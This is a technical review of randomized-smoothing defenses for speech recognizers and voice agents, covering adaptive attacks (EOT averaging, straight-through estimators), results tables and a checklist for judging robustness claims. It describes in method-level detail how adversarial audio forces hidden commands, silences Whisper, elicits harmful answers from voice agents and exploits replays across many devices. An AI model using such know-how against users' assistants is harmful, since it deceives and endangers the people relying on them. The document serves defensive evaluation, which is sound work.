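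Changes of timing are a clear example. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one sample, or a sixteenth of a millisecond, changes it by about 20% of its norm. If the speech changed by the same proportion, the difference would have a norm of 4.4, nearly 100 times R. A recognizer should cope with a uniform delay this short, but an attacker could search for a pattern of slight stretches and delays that does cause errors, and the certificate would not rule it out. Cullen and colleagues likewise note that guarantees of this kind are unlikely to cover attacks that shift or rotate an input.

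An attacker can also add sound before the speech begins. The snippet that Wong and Shen trained to silence Whisper is 0.64 seconds long, and it remained effective on the small models they tested with samples limited to about 0.005. Inserting it delays the speech by 10,240 samples, so the norm of the difference between the new recording and the original is larger than the norm of the speech itself, although the speech is unchanged. Even if the defender treats the snippet as a perturbation of a silent opening, its norm can reach 0.5, or 11 times R. The defender's noise might still disrupt the snippet, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

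Some attackers only have to make the sound seem ordinary, not quiet, so a limit on loudness describes them poorly. Music playing 10 dB below the speaker's voice is plainly audible and would rarely arouse suspicion, yet its norm is about 150 times R. Olivier and Raj include CommanderSong and Adversarial Music among the attacks that work through the air.

A certificate also applies to only one recording. Korzh and colleagues point out that a new recording of the same speaker needs its own certificate, and that current methods don't protect against deepfakes. Certificates cover small perturbations to a recording, and a cloned voice isn't made by adding one.

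They think a defender could certify other kinds of change by randomizing something other than the individual samples. For example, a defender could transcribe copies at random volumes to cover changes of volume. Each certificate would cover only one kind of change, so an attacker could still combine a slight delay with a quiet perturbation.

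## Testing the defense against an attacker who knows about it

Certificates cover only perturbations far quieter than most published attacks, so evidence that smoothing works against louder ones has to come from tests. Tests can easily make a noisy defense look better than it is. An attacker who uses ordinary PGD may fail because the noise disrupts the search, even though a better search would find quiet perturbations that fool the recognizer.

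*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defenses from one machine learning conference, all said to resist white-box attackers. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the broken defenses randomly transformed each image before classifying it, and the new attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

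In these tests, the attacker knows the model's weights, the defense and the distribution of any random noise, but not the particular noise values the defender will draw. An attack designed with this knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

### Averaging over the noise

When the defender adds fresh noise on every run, the attacker computes each gradient on a single noisy copy of the audio. Part of that gradient reflects a weakness that all the copies share, and the rest is specific to that copy's noise and useless against the next copy.

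Suppose for some audio sample, the gradient from a single noisy copy has the right sign 55% of the time. After 50 PGD steps, the attacker has moved that sample about 5 steps in the right direction on average, with a scatter of about 7 steps. If the attacker averages 16 gradients before each step, and the errors are independent and Gaussian, the sign is right 69% of the time. The sample then moves about 19 steps in the right direction on average, with about the same scatter.

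This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). With m noise draws ε₁ … εₘ, the PGD step from the first section becomes

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( (1/m) Σᵢ ∇L(f(x + δ + εᵢ), y) ) )

The attacker now maximizes the average loss over m noisy copies of a recording instead of the loss on the recording alone. This works because the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for each copy. Each step takes m times as much computation, which is a minor obstacle for an attacker with a graphics card.

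Averaging is no use if the individual gradients are missing. A defender who rounds every sample to a multiple of 256, for example, gives the attacker a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. The attacker can get around this with the straight-through estimator. They run the defense normally to get the output, then compute the gradient as if the rounding step had passed its input through unchanged. If g is the defender's processing and g(x) is close to x, the approximation is

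∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), computed at u = g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues also describe a more general version in which the attacker replaces g with any smooth function that behaves similarly, but only when calculating the gradient.

### DeepSpeech2 under an adaptive attack

Olivier and Raj used both techniques against their own defense, averaging 16 gradients at each of 50 PGD steps and using the straight-through estimator for the filter. The table gives WERs on the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech test-clean, capped at 100%. The defended versions of DeepSpeech2 with voting use ROVER with 16 copies.

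| Defense | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned at σ = 0.02, no noise when transcribing | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, noise at σ = 0.02, no vote | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, noise at σ = 0.02, vote | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, noise at σ = 0.01, vote | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 100% |
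| Filter, noise at σ = 0.02, vote | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 83% |

The full defense at σ = 0.02 makes about as many errors under attack at 25 dB as the undefended recognizer makes at 35 dB. An attacker can therefore offset this gain of about 10 dB by making the perturbation roughly three times larger. Olivier and Raj estimate that a listener would still typically struggle to notice the perturbation at 25 dB.

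Fine-tuning provides much of the protection even when the defender adds no noise during transcription. Adding the noise lowers WER by another 11 to 23 points between 35 and 20 dB. This is a larger gain than Żelasko and colleagues got with DeepSpeech2, where noise during transcription helped little once they had trained on noise.

Voting lowers the WER by five points when there is no attack, but by at most four points under attack, and it makes no difference at 30 and 20 dB. This is expected, because ROVER removes errors that vary from copy to copy, and the attacker has searched for a perturbation that causes errors in every copy.

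Doubling the noise from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.02 also helps little. It raises WER by one to three points at 25 to 35 dB and by five points when there is no attack, and lowers it by four points at 20 dB. The lower noise level is therefore the better choice for a defender worried mainly about untargeted attacks.

The version with the filter, in the last row, has by far the worst clean WER, yet it does best against the loudest attacks. Perhaps the filter removes some of the perturbation. But the straight-through estimator may also have weakened the attack. It treats the filter as if it changed nothing, while in the gaps between words the filter can reduce a component to a tenth or less, so the attack may have wasted effort on changes that the filter then removed. By the formula given earlier, the filter has a usable gradient almost everywhere, so a stronger attack could compute it directly or at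 least multiply the straight-through gradient by the gain G. Until someone tries this, the results for the filter are less trustworthy than those for fine-tuning.

Olivier and Raj also tested the full defense against an attacker who doesn't average. At 35 dB, the WER was 29% without averaging and 34% with it. At 20 dB, it was 66% without averaging and either 70% or 77% with it (two tables in the paper disagree). Testing only without averaging would therefore have understated the WER by 4 to 11 points. The difference is probably modest because an attacker who draws new noise at each of 50 steps already averages to some extent.

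They don't report trying more than 16 draws or 50 steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. The WERs in the table therefore measure the damage from one competent attack, and an attack with more draws or steps might do more.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

The Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeds against the defense, but the perturbation has to be much louder. For each recording, Olivier and Raj used whichever of three fixed target sentences was closest in length. The WER against the speaker's words was 100% in every case.

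| Defense | SNR the attack needed | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 dB | 0% |
| Fine-tuned at σ = 0.02, no noise when transcribing | 15 dB | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, noise at σ = 0.02, no vote | 8 dB | 9% |
| Fine-tuned, noise at σ = 0.02, vote | 8 dB | 6% |
| Filter, noise at σ = 0.02, no vote | 5 dB | 13% |
| Filter, noise at σ = 0.02, vote | 5 dB | 6% |

Going from 27 to 8 dB makes the perturbation nine times larger. In the 10-second example, its norm would be about 9, slightly more than the defender's noise at 8, and anyone listening would hear it. Fine-tuning alone accounts for 12 of the 19 dB of improvement.

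The vote slightly helps an attacker who knows about the defense. Olivier and Raj tested six pairs of defenses that differed only in whether they voted, and in all six, the final transcript was closer to the attacker's phrase with the vote. ROVER voting removes errors caused by random noise, so when most copies contain the attacker's phrase, it removes the errors from that phrase too.

These SNRs also depend on how good the search was. A perturbation at 8 dB is enough, but a better search might find a quieter one that works.

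The paper's abstract describes the strongest defense as "robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise". The results for targeted attacks support this reasonably well, since no version of the defense failed until the perturbation was clearly audible. But the results for untargeted attacks contradict it. At 35 dB, where the perturbation is far too quiet for a listener to notice, the defended recognizer gets about a third of the words wrong, compared with 14% without an attack. At 25 dB it gets 60% wrong. The body of the paper claims that the defense lowers the WER by 20 to 50 points for perturbations of 20 dB or quieter, which matches the table much better.

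The defense gives a homeowner real protection against a hidden command to unlock the door. If an attacker tries to ruin a broadcaster's captions, the defense keeps them from becoming useless, but they are still bad.

### Noise on the mel spectrogram

EOT also weakened the defense of Mehlman and colleagues, which adds mel-domain noise before resynthesis. Averaging over five runs raised the WER of the MelGAN version from 52.4% to 63.3% under an untargeted attack with an L2 size of 1.5, and they report a similar effect for the L∞ attack at 0.01. The undefended recognizer had a WER of 87.9% under the L2 attack, so averaging removed about 30% of the defense's benefit. Increasing the number of attack steps from 100 to 250 or 500 changed the results only slightly. Mehlman and colleagues don't report a test with more than five noise draws.

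Mel noise's advantage over ordinary smoothing now looks smaller. Smoothing had a WER of 70.6% under the same L2 attack, with no separate EOT figure reported. But the version of smoothing tested already averages character probabilities over five noisy copies. If the attack computed gradients through the whole defense, it was already averaging over five draws, and smoothing's 70.6% should be compared with mel noise's 63.3% rather than its 52.4%. The advantage of mel noise then shrinks from 18 points to 7.

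They also don't report an EOT test of the WaveGAN defense, where it would be most informative because WaveGAN's own output is random.

### Whisper

Smoothing the base Whisper model at σ = 0.02 lowered its WER under PGD at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but Olivier and Raj do not say whether the attack was adaptive. They describe PGD with an L2 limit and 200 steps, and do not mention averaged gradients or EOT. They had used EOT a year earlier, so they may have used it again without reporting it.

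If the attack on Whisper did not use averaging, the true WER is probably higher. Averaging added 5 points at 35 dB for DeepSpeech2 and 11 for mel noise, so a WER in the 40s would not be surprising for Whisper. That is still roughly half the undefended model's WER or less, so the defense would remain worthwhile for someone who expects to be attacked and can accept the clean WER.

Using a larger model may protect nearly as well as smoothing. In the same paper, the largest Whisper model, with no defense, had a WER of 45.3% under attack at 35 dB and 1.6% on clean speech. The smoothed base model's WER under attack is about 10 points lower, if the attack was a fair test, but its clean WER is 9.6%, six times that of the large model. The obvious next step is to smooth the large model, which also tolerates noise better. Olivier and Raj suggest that larger models might improve the results but did not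 test this, and they warn that smoothing "is not a silver bullet".

### Codecs and voice agents

Work from 2026 shows that even an attack labeled adaptive can be too weak to test a defense properly. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests a different defense, which passes the recording through a neural codec before transcription. Such a codec compresses sound by replacing each piece of its internal description with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list learned in training. It then replaces the difference between the piece and that entry with the nearest entry in a second codebook, and so on.

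The defense appeared to work very well against an attacker who ignored the codec. With perturbations limited to 0.001 per sample, it reduced the WER of the base Whisper model from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%, depending on the codec. A medium number of codebooks worked best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation.

They then tried two attacks that took the codec into account. One combined the straight-through estimator with EOT over eight slightly noisy copies. The other replaced the choice of the nearest codebook entry, for the gradient calculation only, with an average of all the entries, weighted towards the nearer ones. During the attack, the weighting was gradually sharpened until nearly all the weight was on one entry. The straight-through attack tended to overstate the codec's robustness. Averaging over the noisy copies could not correct this,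 because all eight gradients left out the codebook's effect in the same way. The attack with weighted averages largely removed the advantage of using a medium number of codebooks.

This casts some doubt on the most recent test of smoothing. Shamsaie and Modarressi applied input smoothing, modeled on Olivier and Raj's, to a voice agent that receives audio through the same type of codec. Their perturbations stayed at or below the masking threshold, and the attacker took 1,000 steps from each of five starting points. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at the highest loudness they allowed.

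| Defense | Forcing a chosen response | Silencing the agent | Getting a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian noise in training only | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% |
| Smoothing of the input | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% |
| Training on PGD attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| Their own method | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% |

Smoothing cut the attack success rates by about two thirds, but training on attacks did better, and smoothing had the worst speech quality and turn-taking of all the defenses. This agrees with the older results. Adding noise during training helps a good deal by itself, and adding it at run time provides some further protection but degrades performance.

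Shamsaie and Modarressi describe all these attacks as adaptive, but they passed gradients through the codec with the straight-through estimator, which Prescott and colleagues found too optimistic. The estimator works well enough to break the undefended agent, but it is less certain that it works as well against the defended ones. They also don't say how many noise draws the attacker averaged when attacking the smoothed agent.

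Other recent attacks on speech language models, which answer spoken questions directly, were not adapted to smoothing. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built perturbations of at most 0.0001 per sample, about three steps on the 16-bit scale, that make a model keep generating output until it reaches its length limit. The perturbations worked on 84% to 87% of recordings with two models, while random noise in their place never had this effect. The researchers did not average over added noise when building the perturbations, so a defender's noise, which could easily be 100 times stronger, might disrupt them. That would still not show how well smoothing works against an attacker who has prepared for it.

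An attacker who plans to use a loudspeaker has to prepare for noise anyway. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) attacks the speech language model Qwen2-Audio, applying random noise, random time shifts and random spectrogram masking while computing the sound. These steps are meant to help the attack cope with rooms and microphones, but the method is essentially EOT with one draw per step. Attackers who work over the air therefore already use the technique used to attack smoothing, though they may have to increase the noise in their calculations to match the defender's.

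Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of the complete defense (fine-tuning, noise and voting) on Whisper large-v3 or any newer recognizer, and the best evidence still comes from one designed in 2015.

### An attacker who tries again

A WER or success rate describes a single attempt. A randomized defense draws new noise each time, so an attacker can play the same recording again and hope for a luckier draw. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

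1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The attacker needs no gradients for this and only has to replay the audio.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. With smoothing over 100 copies, as in the original method, accuracy still fell as the attacker made more attempts. It fell faster with fewer copies, because a vote over fewer copies varies more.

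A speech defender who votes over 16 copies is therefore fairly vulnerable. If a hidden command appears in 30% of noisy transcripts and the assistant obeys any command that a majority contain, the command would get a majority in 2.6% of 16-copy votes. An attacker who tried 50 times would then have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. With 64 copies, the command would get a majority only about once in 4,000 votes, and the chance over 50 attempts would fall to about 1%. Using more than 16 copies did not improve accuracy, but it does help against a persistent attacker, provided that the command appears in fewer than half of the transcripts.

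Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the assistant locks after three refused commands, the attacker's chance of success falls from 64% to about 6%. The limit does not help if the attacker can reach many devices at once. Sadasivan and colleagues describe an attacker who plays a sound in a public space to reach other people's assistants. If the sound reaches 1,000 assistants and has a 2% chance of working on each, about 20 will carry out the command.

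Repetition matters much less for untargeted attacks. Someone who wants to spoil live captions has one chance at each sentence.

### Using the same noise every time

A defender can stop the replays by drawing the noise once and reusing it. The same file then always gives the same transcript, so an attack that fails once will keep failing. Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defenses like this wherever possible. When they attacked smoothed image classifiers with PGD, fixed and fresh noise gave the same accuracy once the vote used about five copies. They conclude that the protection comes from combining the answers for several inputs near the original, rather than from the attacker's ignorance of the noise.

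Fresh noise may still have an advantage over a single fixed noise pattern. In one test of an image defense that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed pattern, 83% with two used in turn, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

Fixing the noise invalidates the certificate, because the theorem applies only to random noise that the attacker cannot anticipate. An attacker who knows the 16 noise patterns can search for a perturbation that works on those 16 copies. A defender might well accept losing the certificate, since those available for speech cover only very quiet perturbations. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on speech, where a perturbation has to produce or destroy a whole sentence.

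Keeping the noise fixed also has practical limits. Sound played through a room reaches the microphone slightly differently each time, so each replay over the air is a new attempt even if the defender's noise never changes. A defender might instead compute the noise from the file itself, so that an exact copy always gets the same noise, but an attacker could then change one sample by one step and get a new draw of noise.

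### Signs that an attack was too weak

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defense is misleading the attack instead of resisting it:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on size does not always succeed.
- Random guessing finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
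- A much larger perturbation does not succeed much more often.

Some published speech results come close to these. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, seven-step PGD damaged the undefended recognizer far more than the single-step attack did, but the two attacks did almost exactly the same damage once the defender added weak noise. This suggests that the noise was pushing PGD in the wrong direction and that averaging would have restored some of its strength.

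Shamsaie and Modarressi report that attacks meant to force a chosen response succeeded less than 9% of the time against their own method at every loudness from 20 dB below the masking threshold up to the threshold. The perturbation's amplitude grows tenfold over that range, but the success rate can have risen by less than 9 percentage points. The defense may be robust, but a test with much louder perturbations would show whether the attack works against it at all.

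Olivier and Raj's DeepSpeech2 results look more credible, because the WER of the fine-tuned defense rises steadily as the perturbation grows and reaches 100% at 15 dB.

Random guessing is impractical in a space of 160,000 dimensions, so Lucas and colleagues search a small slice of it, with one to six dimensions, and run PGD in the same slice. On an image defense already known to mislead gradients, one run of PGD found 63% of the images that any method could attack, while a grid search found 95%. On an undefended model, one run of PGD found 92%, and ten runs found all of them. The comparison requires a deterministic model, so researchers have to fix the noise to use it on smoothing. Comparing with attacks that don't use gradients is less informative for smoothing, because randomness also hampers attacks that work by querying the model.

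### A checklist for judging a robustness claim

1. Check what the attacker knew. The paper should say how the attack handled each part of the defense, including the noise, any filter or codec, and the vote.
2. Look for the number of noise draws per step, and for evidence that more draws, more steps and new starting points no longer raise the WER.
3. If the attack used a straight-through estimator, see whether the researchers also tried a closer approximation or the true gradient.
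4. Find the perturbation size at which the defense fails completely. If the paper gives none, the attack may be broken.
5. Compare the WER under attack with the clean WER on the same recordings. A defense that takes 60% down to 40% is less impressive if it also takes 8% up to 36%.
6. Look for results with each part of the defense removed. Fine-tuning may be doing most of the work, and voting may be doing almost none.
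7. Read untargeted and targeted results separately, and check that the attacks used more than one limit on size. Noise shaped to resist an L2 attack did badly against an L∞ attack.
8. Convert the perturbation size to an SNR and compare it with what a listener would notice. "Inaudible" should refer to a stated level or a listening test.
9. For targeted attacks on a randomized defense, ask for the chance of at least one success in 10, 50 or 1,000 attempts.
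10. If the paper offers a certificate, check that it covers the system as deployed, and compare the certified SNR with that of the attacks in the tests.
11. Note the recognizer and the number of recordings. A result from 100 audiobook sentences on DeepSpeech2 is a reason to test a current recognizer, not a substitute for doing so.
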